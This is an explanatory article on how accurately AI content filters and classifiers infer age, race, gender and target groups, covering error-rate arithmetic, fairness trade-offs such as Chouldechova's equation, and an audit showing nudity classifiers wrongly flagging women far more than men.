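The company appears to have swapped two of its printed results. It gives an accuracy of 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictional ones, but the counts show the reverse. According to the counts, the filter wrongly flagged 2.6% of realistic adults, rather than the 0.7% implied by the printed accuracy.

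OpenAI put the classifier's precision at about 81%. Most of the wrong flags were drawings and other fictional images of children, which the policy allowed. Among realistic images, nearly 98% of those labeled "child" showed a child, but the test contained more realistic images of children than of adults.

The more cautious classifier for 4o image generation made far more mistakes about adults. With a recall of 77.6%, it failed to label about 206 of the 919 photorealistic adults in OpenAI's test as "photorealistic adult." At most about 20 of them could have received the third label, "no photorealistic person," because the classifier missed only about 1% of all photorealistic people in the test. It must therefore have labeled at least about 185 adults, around one in five, as children.

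That is nearly eight times the rate for Sora, while recall for children was about the same, at 97%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used different images, and the second set may have included more young-looking adults. Neither evaluation gives the adults' ages, so an average of 2.6% could mean almost no errors for people over 40 and many for 20-year-olds.

Neither document breaks the errors down by race or gender, although OpenAI warned about racial bias in Sora's case. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't either. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, child-safety teams need to know, among other things, how accurately their tools estimate age across demographic groups. The article warns that without such information, teams set thresholds incorrectly and send the wrong cases to human reviewers.

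### Ten thousand uploads

Suppose users upload 10,000 realistic photographs, of which 9,500 show only adults and 500 show children. At Sora's error rates, the filter would flag about 489 of the photographs with children and 250 of those with only adults. Its precision would be 66%, so about a third of the flagged photographs would show only adults.

OpenAI reported a precision of 80% for the 4o classifier's "photorealistic child" label, but more than half of the photorealistic people in its test were children. In a set with a smaller share of children, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 485 pictures of children and 1,900 of adults, and precision would fall to around 20%.

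Now suppose that a fifth of the adults belong to a group whose ages the Sora filter tends to underestimate, and that its error rate for them is twice as high.

| | Adults | Error rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 7,600 | 2.6% | 200 |
| Affected group | 1,900 | 5.3% | 100 |

If error rates were equal, 50 of the affected group's pictures would be wrongly flagged. Instead, 100 are, while the number for everyone else is unchanged. The group makes up 20% of the adults but a third of those wrongly flagged.

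The company might not notice, because the error rate for all adults rises only from 2.6% to 3.2% and precision falls from 66% to 62%. If the group made up 2% of the adults, doubling its error rate would add only five wrong flags among 9,500 adults.

The same doubling would add many more wrongly flagged pictures in a stricter filter. If the filter wrongly flagged one adult in five, as the 4o classifier did in OpenAI's test, the number of wrongly flagged pictures in the affected group would rise from about 380 to 760. A company that makes its filter more cautious therefore has more reason to check whether errors are spread evenly across groups.

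The doubling is an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ratio for either classifier. Even a measured ratio of two would not prove that the classifier underestimates one group's ages. The group's members might be younger, and most classifiers will mistake more 20-year-olds than 40-year-olds for children. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to compare adults of the same age across groups.

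## How accurately text reveals a person's group

A text filter may have to identify which group a sentence is about, what race its author is, or how old the user is. A filter can be good at one of these tasks and useless at another. For example, it might recognize nearly every insult against immigrants but be unable to tell whether an immigrant wrote the text.

### The group under attack

In one prompt from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a language model must choose from a list the social group that a text most directly addresses or implies. If the text targets several groups about equally, the model should answer "other." An insult aimed at Muslim immigrants could plausibly be labeled as targeting Muslims, immigrants or "other," so two careful readers might understand it the same way and still label it differently.

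Other researchers test whether a model recognizes hate equally well whichever group it targets. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies on 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detectors. They filled each template with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Because only the group changed, the surrounding words could not explain a difference in the results.

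All four models had a balanced accuracy of at least 95%, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of harmless ones allowed. But Hy4 Preview missed about 9% of the hateful sentences about women and only about 1% of the same sentences about the other groups. DeepSeek Flash missed about 5% and 0.5%, respectively. The other two models had a small gap or almost none, so the problem is avoidable.

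The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. These contrasts are better evidence of a pattern than of its cause, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict.

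When the researchers added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, the gap for women shrank slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The definition didn't list immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more attacks on immigrants, sometimes giving that omission as its reason. A company that lists protected groups in its filter's instructions could therefore weaken protection for a group it leaves out.

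Hate detection was also worst for texts about women in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which averages the results of eight models for each of ten target groups. It uses AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.57 for texts about women, 0.58 for Black people, 0.59 for Muslims and for white people, and 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. These scores are far worse than the HateCheck results, but the models and texts differed, and HateCheck's short sentences are probably easier to judge than most of what people post.

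More capable models don't necessarily treat groups more equally. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates each model's "hate threshold," which is how severe a comment about a group must be before the model labels it hateful. Most models had a lower threshold for comments about Jewish people. For comments about Black people, the models that scored higher on a general capability index mostly had higher thresholds, while the weaker models all had lower ones. A platform that switched to a more capable model might therefore remove fewer attacks on Black people, even if its policy stayed the same.

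None of these three comparisons measures how often a model identifies the right group. A model could correctly flag an insult against Sikhs but misidentify the target as Muslims, which would matter only under a rule that ranks groups.

Some deployed filters make such judgments, including OpenAI's moderation model and Facebook's software after the 2020 change. But Wang and Song prompted general-purpose models, so a platform's own filter might make different mistakes.

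### Slurs, quotations and codes

A filter can identify the group correctly and still misclassify the sentence. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models. All but one of the detectors did badly on the items about gay people. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, correctly flagged 87 of these items as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of about 15%. One sentence that detectors got wrong was "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight."

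The language models in Wang and Song's test were much less likely to treat a group's name as offensive. Many of their remaining errors came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or neutral way. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% of those about any other group, and eight of its 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. The gap was much smaller on templates that were identical for every group.

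Quoted abuse causes a different error. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (about 16%) that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Some of its explanations correctly identified the offensive words as a quotation, but it flagged them anyway. Training such a model to detect quotation marks wouldn't help much, because the error lies in how it applies the rule. The errors were spread evenly across groups, but they would still mostly affect people who report or oppose abuse.

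Coded references are harder to test because they change. A filter whose training data ended before "wipipo" became common might not connect it with white people. Unusual spellings of ordinary words are a milder problem. They appeared in nine of Hy4's 32 misses about women, but Hy4 tended to miss the normally spelled versions too, so the spelling was probably not the main obstacle. The shared templates name each group openly, so a model that does well on them could still fail on nicknames and numerical codes.

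A human moderator judging a reclaimed slur would often want to know who wrote it. The filter would have to infer the author's group, which is considerably harder than finding a group's name in a sentence.

### Race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the race of someone in the United States from a surname and a location, often a small census area. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

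P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place)

The first factor on the right is the share of a racial group's members who have that surname, and the second is the group's share of the local population. Both come from the census. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program multiplies the two factors for each group and then scales the products to add up to 100%.

Consider a woman called Alicia Freeman who lives in a mostly white neighborhood. The numbers are invented.

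| | Share of group named Freeman | Share of neighborhood | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 80% | 0.032% | 60% |
| Black | 0.20% | 10% | 0.020% | 38% |
| Hispanic | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 2% |

In this example, the surname is five times as common among Black people, but BISG still gives Freeman a higher probability of being white because so many of her neighbors are white. If she moved to a neighborhood that was 30% white, 50% Black and 20% Hispanic, her estimated probability of being Black would rise to 88%.

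This makes BISG much better at estimating totals than at labeling individuals. If 100 people named Freeman lived in the first neighborhood, the probabilities would imply that about 38 were Black. A program that gave each person the most likely label would call all 100 white. According to *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race inference for fair lending, Argyle and Barber (2024) found that BISG does make this kind of error, often misclassifying members of racial minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white.

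BISG also assumes that people of the same race have the same mix of surnames wherever they live, as *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) explains. This isn't quite true, since among Asian Americans, the surname Kim is presumably more common in a Korean neighborhood than in a Vietnamese one. The paper's improved method therefore adds voter file data on where surnames occur. Rare names are another weakness, because the census surname files leave out many minority surnames.

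*The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports error rates for a similar method, also based on surnames and places, on voters in North Carolina. The method assigned 15.1% of voters to the wrong group, but the errors were very uneven:

| Voters | Assigned to another group |
|---|---|
| White | 7.5% |
| Black | 29.1% |
| Hispanic | 30.3% |
| Asian | 36.2% |

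In the other direction, about 24% of the voters labeled Black appear to have belonged to another group. Adding first names reduced the overall error to 12.1%, and adding middle names as well reduced it to 10.0%.

These papers describe BISG as a tool for studying lending, housing and voting, and companies can also use it to look for unequal treatment across many customers. To use it in a filter, a company would have to link each prompt to the user's real name and address, because prompts rarely contain this information and a name in a prompt may belong to a character or a colleague. Even then, BISG would mislabel roughly three in ten Black users if it were no more accurate than the method tested in North Carolina.

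### Why a dialect score is not a race label

Dialect in a text can be a clue to the writer's group. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built a widely used model of dialect from Twitter messages tagged with the author's location. They matched each location with census figures for the neighborhood's racial makeup. The model then learned which words were associated with each of four demographic categories (African American, Hispanic, Asian and white), and it allowed a single message to mix several categories.

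The model no longer needs a location to estimate how much of a new message's language fits each category. A message might score 0.8 on the African American category and 0.1 on the white one. The 0.8 estimates how much of the message's wording fits the language that the model associated with Black neighborhoods. It doesn't mean that the author has an 80% chance of being Black.

The training data didn't include writers' statements of their race. Text by a white resident of a mostly Black neighborhood therefore contributed to what the model learned about African American language, and the reverse was true for a Black resident of a mostly white suburb. To check the results, Blodgett and colleagues looked for known features of African American English, such as the "be" in "he be working," which marks a habitual action. This check can show that the model detects a dialect, but it can't measure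 the model's error rate for Black or white writers.

Even perfect dialect detection would be a poor guide to race. Many Black Americans don't use African American English, or use it with friends but not at work, and some people who aren't Black grew up speaking it. If Black authors wrote 150 of 1,000 messages and used the dialect in 40% of them, while everyone else used it in 4% of theirs, a perfect detector would find 60 messages by Black authors and 34 by others. A company that treated the dialect as a sign of race would be wrong about more than a third of the messages it labeled as written by Black authors, and would miss 60% of the messages that Black authors wrote.

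Researchers have mainly used the model to study whether other software, including hate speech filters, treats dialects differently. The score doesn't have to reveal a writer's race for that purpose, because a filter that penalizes a dialect burdens everyone who writes in it.

### Age from behavior in ChatGPT

ChatGPT openly predicts its users' ages, a feature that OpenAI began rolling out on consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has stated. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person discusses. A stated date of birth doesn't determine the prediction, which can change later. A middle-school teacher who spends her afternoons writing algebra exercises might therefore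 resemble one of her students to the model.

If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to the teen version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The user can still chat, write and create images, but ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI says the system also defaults to this version when the estimate is uncertain or information is missing, so, like the cautious image classifier for 4o, it puts more adults under restrictions meant for minors.

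OpenAI's two announcements and its help page don't say how often the system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

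Teenagers who state their real age are easy to classify, so if the 12% includes them, the system must have missed more than 12% of those who lied. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test that simulated such users. Testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts into the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged it.

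The result suggests that the system does not readily catch children who lie about their age. But the test included too few accounts to establish a miss rate, and a week may be too short for a model that relies on patterns over time. Testers acting as children may also have left different traces from those real children leave.

Evidence about the opposite error, classifying adults as minors, is even weaker. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in teen mode, but complaints can't show how common this is. Even a low error rate would affect many people. The Youth AI Safety Institute puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If 900 million of them are adults, a 2% error rate would restrict 18 million.

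Those adults can appeal, unlike someone whose photograph an image filter misjudges. OpenAI sends them to Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the files within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. If it confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. But verification isn't available for every account, and the selfie check also judges age from a face, so the 25-year-old who looks 16 might fail it too and have to upload her ID.

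## What it means for a filter to block one group more than another

If a filter mistakes a 25-year-old for a 16-year-old, she knows it got her age wrong, but not whether it makes more mistakes about people like her. Finding out requires comparing groups, and the answer can depend on whether the comparison uses false positive rates, recall, precision or the share of all of a group's items that the filter blocks.

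Suppose a filter checks 1,000 pictures of people from each of two groups, A and B. Of these, 20 pictures of group A and 100 of group B break the policy. The filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images blocked | 67 of 1,000 (6.7%) | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) |
| False positive rate | 49 of 980 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
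| Recall | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Precision | 18 of 67 (27%) | 90 of 135 (67%) |

For both groups, the filter blocks one harmless picture in 20 and misses one violation in ten. Someone who only counted blocks would still conclude that it is harder on group B, because it blocks twice as many of that group's pictures. Reviewing the blocked pictures would instead suggest that the filter is unfair to group A, because 73% of that group's blocks are mistakes, compared with 33% for group B.

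### Who is harmed

If a filter's false positive rate is higher for one group, users get more undeserved refusals for pictures of that group, and the people pictured may never find out. If its recall is lower for one group, more fake nudes of that group or insults about it get through. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, therefore sorts hateful messages by the group they target.

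Precision matters most when a block has consequences beyond one picture. If a company suspended every user whose upload it blocked, nearly three in four suspensions over pictures of group A would be undeserved. The share of items blocked matters to everyone who views the remaining items, because a group can become less visible even if every block was correct.

Leniency toward a group's speakers may leave its readers with less protection. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) distinguishes the people who post a claim, the people it is about and the people who read it. One person can have more than one of these roles. The paper argues that when Facebook reduced its scrutiny of some conservative sources after complaints of bias, conservative readers became more likely to see misinformation.

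### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The uneven precision in the table follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. In the terms used here, it is:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

The violation rate p, the share of a group's items that break the policy, is 2% for group A and 10% for group B. Because p differs between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the filter is perfect.

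Suppose the company insists on 67% precision for both groups and keeps recall at 90%. The filter can then wrongly block only nine harmless pictures of group A, a false positive rate of 0.9%, while group B's rate stays at 5%. Keeping group A's rate at 5% too would mean 49 wrongful blocks, so 67% precision would require 98 correct ones, but only 20 pictures of group A break the policy. Blocking equal shares of both groups' pictures at the same recall would mean blocking 135 pictures of group A, 117 of them harmless.

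Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both were right, but the software could not have satisfied both sides because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

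*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the pictures given a 70% chance of violating the policy do violate it. The second is that harmless pictures get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that violating pictures do too. A filter can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal violation rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those is nearly true.

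### Do different violation rates excuse unequal errors?

A filter doesn't have to block harmless pictures of one group at a higher rate just because that group breaks the rules more often. In the table, group B's violation rate is five times group A's, but their false positive rates are the same. A company accused of blocking too many harmless pictures of one group therefore can't defend the gap just by pointing to the group's higher violation rate. It has to accept some inequality between the groups, but it can choose which kind.

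A better defense is that the company holds everyone to one standard. Suppose a filter accurately estimates each picture's chance of violating the policy and blocks everything above 50%. A group with more violations will usually have more harmless pictures that look suspicious and fewer harmless pictures overall, so its false positive rate will tend to be higher. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that a higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a stricter threshold, or only that it has a higher violation rate. To equalize the false positive rates, the company would generally have to block some pictures from one group and allow equally risky pictures from the other.

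Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a gap of this kind isn't unfair. He imagines a teacher whose B grades are right 80% of the time and otherwise go to papers that deserved an A. In one section, 20 of 30 papers deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives two of them (10%) a B. In another section, only ten deserve an A, and four of them (40%) get a B. A student in the second section can complain about his own grade, but in Long's view he can't complain that the grading was unfair to his section, because a B was equally reliable in both.

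That seems right about the teacher, but a filter may not be calibrated. Long agrees that miscalibration is unfair because it amounts to applying a different threshold to one group. For example, if an age filter with a cutoff of 18 underestimates one group's ages by two years, people in that group must be 20 to pass.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a filter treats groups fairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighborhood. Its scores can be calibrated for both black and white applicants, yet the bank can still reject creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. Similarly, a filter that gave every beach photograph the same score could block harmless ones.

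The violation rate may also be wrong, because it depends on who labels the pictures. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulates moderation by different mixes of people and finds that the mix affects how well different groups are protected from content they consider toxic. Suppose annotators mistakenly marked 50 harmless pictures of group B, such as pictures of women lifting weights, as violations, and the filter learned to block 90% of those too. The company would still measure a false positive rate of 5%, but the true rate would be 90 of 950, or 9.5%. Half of the group's pictures labeled as violations would actually be harmless.

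Finally, one standard for everyone is fair only if mistakes cost everyone about the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best threshold from the costs and benefits of each outcome. If only errors have a cost, their formula becomes:

threshold = cost of a wrongful block / (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block anything with at least a 10% chance of being a violation. If wrongful blocks harm one group more, for instance by removing its health information, then by Long's argument that group could have a higher threshold. The kind of decision also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A refusal is far milder than detention, but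 if users can't appeal it, mistakes also go uncorrected.

A higher violation rate in one group can explain a gap in false positive rates, but a company that uses this defense should publish calibration and violation rates by group and say who labeled the data. Equal false positive rates don't prove much by themselves. In data on Florida defendants, Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalize those rates by degrading the risk scores for black defendants until the scores were barely better than random guesses.

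### When a filter infers gender or race

A filter can have a higher false positive rate for one group than for another without detecting group membership. Long gives the example of a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organizer doesn't know anyone's height, so the organizer excludes people with a long stride. This wrongly excludes a larger share of the men who could safely go than of the women who could, although the rule uses only stride. To equalize the shares, the organizer would have to take sex into account.

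Whether a filter infers gender is a question about how it reaches its decisions. Gender might change the filter's decision, or it might only be readable from the filter's internal state.

To test whether a filter picks up gender, researchers feed it pictures, record the numbers it computes before producing a score, and train a small program called a probe to predict gender from them. If the probe is right 95% of the time, those numbers probably contain information about gender. But a nudity filter has to process bodies, so even one that treated women and men alike might produce this result. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success can't show that the model uses the same information. A probe may also memorize its training examples, which researchers can check by testing how well it learns random labels.

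To test whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from a language model's internal state and measures how much the predictions change. It tested grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, and Belinkov reports that removing some of them made little difference even though they were easy to read from the internal state. Another method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the internal state from one input to another. If copying the part that encodes "woman" into the internal state for a man's picture raised the nudity score, that would be good evidence that gender affects the verdict. Such experiments work only if researchers can isolate the property, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that amnesic probing assumes they can remove it without disturbing anything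 else.

Outsiders usually can't see a filter's internal state, but they can run the counterfactual test, or swap test, on many pairs of harmless items that differ only in the group. In symbols, the filter f uses gender if there is some item for which

f(everything else, woman) ≠ f(everything else, man)

If the filter's answers vary randomly, the testers have to submit each version several times and compare how often each one gets blocked. A consistent difference shows that the attribute affects the decision. This effect counts as hidden inference if nobody built the filter to detect the attribute.

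Swapping one group for another is harder in a picture than in a sentence. In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) generated 40,904 images at Google and considered a filter that would block the 5% with the highest scores for sexual content. For prompts that named no gender, it would have blocked 4.8% of the images that software labeled as showing feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of those labeled as showing masculine-presenting people. The order was reversed for matched prompts, such as "a female doctor sits in an office" and the same sentence with "male," where the filter would have blocked 1.2% of the images from female prompts and 2.4% of those from male prompts.

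Neither result isolates the filter's response to gender. In the first comparison, the image model may have drawn the women in more revealing clothes. In the second, changing one word of the prompt produced a whole new picture. A cleaner test would edit a finished picture to change only the person's apparent gender.

### Clothes, dialect and bare skin

A filter may also respond to a proxy for a group instead of to the group itself. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes between whether a feature can reveal a group, whether a decision uses that feature, and whether it uses the feature because it reveals the group. A gene test for sickle cell anemia correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease isn't using it as a substitute for race.

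Clothing is a harder case. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), Gianluca Mauro, one of the reporters, tested a Microsoft tool on photographs of himself. The tool rated him below 22% for "raciness" when he was bare-chested in long pants, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was next to him instead.

This test swapped a garment, and the tool clearly responded to the bra. Testing for gender would have required a woman in the same pose and the same bra. If she also scored 97%, the tool would not be using the wearer's gender, but nearly all the resulting blocks would still affect women. This could reasonably be called hidden inference if the tool had learned to treat bras as racy because its training labels treated women's bodies as racy. To check, Tschantz suggests retraining a model on data where the feature no longer reveals the group and seeing whether the model still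 uses the feature. He cautions that there is no standard way to remove the link between the feature and the group.

How good a proxy dialect is for race depends on who uses the service. Suppose a filter gives "he be working late" a higher toxicity score than "he usually works late." This penalizes a feature of African American English, but it doesn't show whether the filter infers race. In the earlier example, 40% of Black authors' messages and 4% of everyone else's were in the dialect. At those rates, Black authors write only about 17% of the dialect messages on a site where they write 2% of all messages, and about 91% on a site where they write half. The same filter therefore relies on a weak proxy for race on the first site and a strong one on the second.

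A rule about bare skin can affect groups differently without inferring who anyone is. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures skin exposure in generated images as follows:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

Each term is an area in pixels. The paper uses the ratio to study sexualized images, but a company could use it to block every picture scoring above, say, 0.4. A dancer whose traditional dress leaves the chest and legs bare might score 0.5, and a man in a suit 0.03. Changing only the dancer's apparent gender or ethnicity would not change the ratio if the software recognized skin equally well on everyone. The rule would therefore pass the swap test, yet still block far more pictures from communities where people wear less.

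Whether those blocks count as errors depends on the policy. If the policy forbids any picture with a ratio above 0.4, every block is correct. The false positive rate is zero for every group, recall and precision are 100%, and groups differ only in the share of their pictures that is blocked. If the policy forbids sexual images and the filter uses the ratio only to find them, the dancer's picture is a false positive, and her community's false positive rate will probably be higher.

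## Whose images are blocked

Most public evidence about whose harmless pictures AI services block comes from nudity filters, and it mainly concerns perceived gender. In the most detailed test, one classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of photographs of women and 0.66% of photographs of men. Another produced almost the same results for women and men on one of two sets of photographs, so a filter can screen for nudity without such a large gap.

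### Three nudity classifiers

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers that developers have used to filter datasets or generated pictures. ("NSFW" means "not safe for work," which here mostly means sexual.) The first, NSFW-CNN, scores an image in five categories, and the researchers counted an image as flagged if it scored above 0.7 for "porn." They used the same threshold for the second, which came from LAION, an organization that publishes huge collections of captioned web images. LAION offered the classifier to people who wanted to filter its set of 5 billion images. The third, the safety checker in the free image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, replaces a flagged picture with a black one.

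The photographs came from two collections, GCC and COCO, in which annotators had labeled people by perceived gender and skin tone. The researchers used only pictures in which everyone belonged to the same perceived group. They treated all these photographs as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. For comparison, they ran the classifiers on 11,685 pictures without people.

| Share wrongly flagged | GCC, women | GCC, men | COCO, women | COCO, men | No people |
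|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

(For NSFW-CNN on pictures without people, the paper prints 0.397%, but its count of 10 flagged pictures works out to 0.09%.)

LAION's classifier flagged about 748 of the 4,037 photographs of women in GCC and 47 of the 7,069 photographs of men. Women appeared in 36% of the photographs but in 94% of those flagged.

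The photographs may explain some of this gap. GCC is a loosely filtered collection from the web, and Leu and colleagues suspect that it contains more pictures that resemble NSFW material. If it includes lingerie advertisements, for example, a stricter reviewer might consider some of those 748 flags correct. But the same classifier also flagged women more than six times as often as men on COCO. The researchers found that most of the women in the flagged pictures were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had a feminine or gender-nonconforming appearance.

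The test included no pictures that broke a nudity rule. Leu and colleagues explain that reliable collections of such pictures are lacking and that downloading them raises ethical problems. Their results therefore can't show whether LAION's classifier, which has many false positives, also catches more real nudity than the others, or whether any of the three classifiers misses more abusive images of one group than of another.

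### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people on both sets of photographs. On GCC, LAION's classifier flagged 8.4% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of pictures of darker-skinned people. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 5.2% and 1.6%. This reverses the pattern in *Gender Shades*, where the systems made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

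The skin-tone result is less certain than the gender result. GCC had 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people but only 1,048 of darker-skinned people, and NSFW-CNN flagged only one picture in the darker-skinned group. Leu and colleagues also didn't compare skin tones separately for women and men, so the share of women in each group could have affected the result. At the rates for LAION's classifier, the overall false positive rate would be about 7.8% if 40% of the pictures were of women and about 4.2% if 20% were, even if skin tone made no difference.

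A classifier that is less sensitive to nudity on darker skin may have a low false positive rate for darker-skinned people, but it will also let through more fake nudes of them.

Only GCC had labels for perceived age. The results differed widely between classifiers:

| Share wrongly flagged | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
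| Stable Diffusion's checker | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

According to the paper's text, LAION's classifier flagged children most and Stable Diffusion's checker flagged people aged 15 to 29 most, but the figures in the paper's table show the opposite.

Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies who were naked or in diapers. Bare skin probably explains some of these mistakes, though the researchers couldn't explain why the rate for children was so high. A filter could wrongly flag a parent's picture of a baby in a paddling pool even if it correctly identifies the subject as a baby, which is a separate problem from mistaking adults for children.

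### What the heat maps show

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture led to a flag. For LAION's classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker, they used RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. The parts that affect the score most appear in red.

For LAION's classifier, the red area was on the face in almost every picture. In one photograph of a woman next to a man, it was on the woman's face, although the man showed much more skin. Leu and colleagues conclude that women's faces were a stronger signal of NSFW content than men's bare torsos. If so, a woman who chose a photograph in which she wore more clothing might still have it blocked.

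Covering the face changed the score, which is good evidence that the face affected it. The evidence that the classifier responded to gender is weaker, because makeup, an expression or a close camera angle could have had the same effect, and the maps in the paper are only examples. A swap test on the faces would show whether gender was the cause.

One plausible explanation is that the explicit pictures in the training data mostly showed women, often with their faces visible. A classifier could then lower its training error by using a woman's face as a proxy for sexual content, which would be hidden inference.

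The other two classifiers also responded to women's faces, but Stable Diffusion's checker did so less. It also wrongly flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and donuts. In the donut pictures, the red area was around the hole.

### How Stable Diffusion's checker works

Stable Diffusion's checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into long lists of numbers. CLIP learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists. The developers of the checker ran a set of sexual concepts through CLIP and stored the resulting lists. When Stable Diffusion generates a picture, the checker makes a list for the picture and compares it with each stored concept:

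similarity = (picture · concept) / (length of picture × length of concept)

The dot means the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The real lists are much longer, but if the picture's list were (3, 4) and the concept's were (4, 3), the top of the fraction would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, for a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

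The checker blocks a picture if its similarity to any one concept is above the threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.25, a picture that scored 0.26 for "nude" and close to zero for everything else would be replaced with a black image, while one that scored 0.24 for every concept would pass. The procedure does not check whether the picture contains a person, which may explain why a picture of a donut can be blocked.

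The developers didn't publish the list of concepts. Leu and colleagues counted 17, while *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at 20, including "nude," "sex" and "porn."

This design may also explain the checker's small gender gap. It wasn't trained on pictures labeled safe or unsafe, so it couldn't have learned from such labels to associate women's faces with unsafe content. On COCO, it flagged pictures of people only slightly more often than pictures without people, which suggests that many of its mistakes had little to do with who was shown. But CLIP has its own biases, so the design doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

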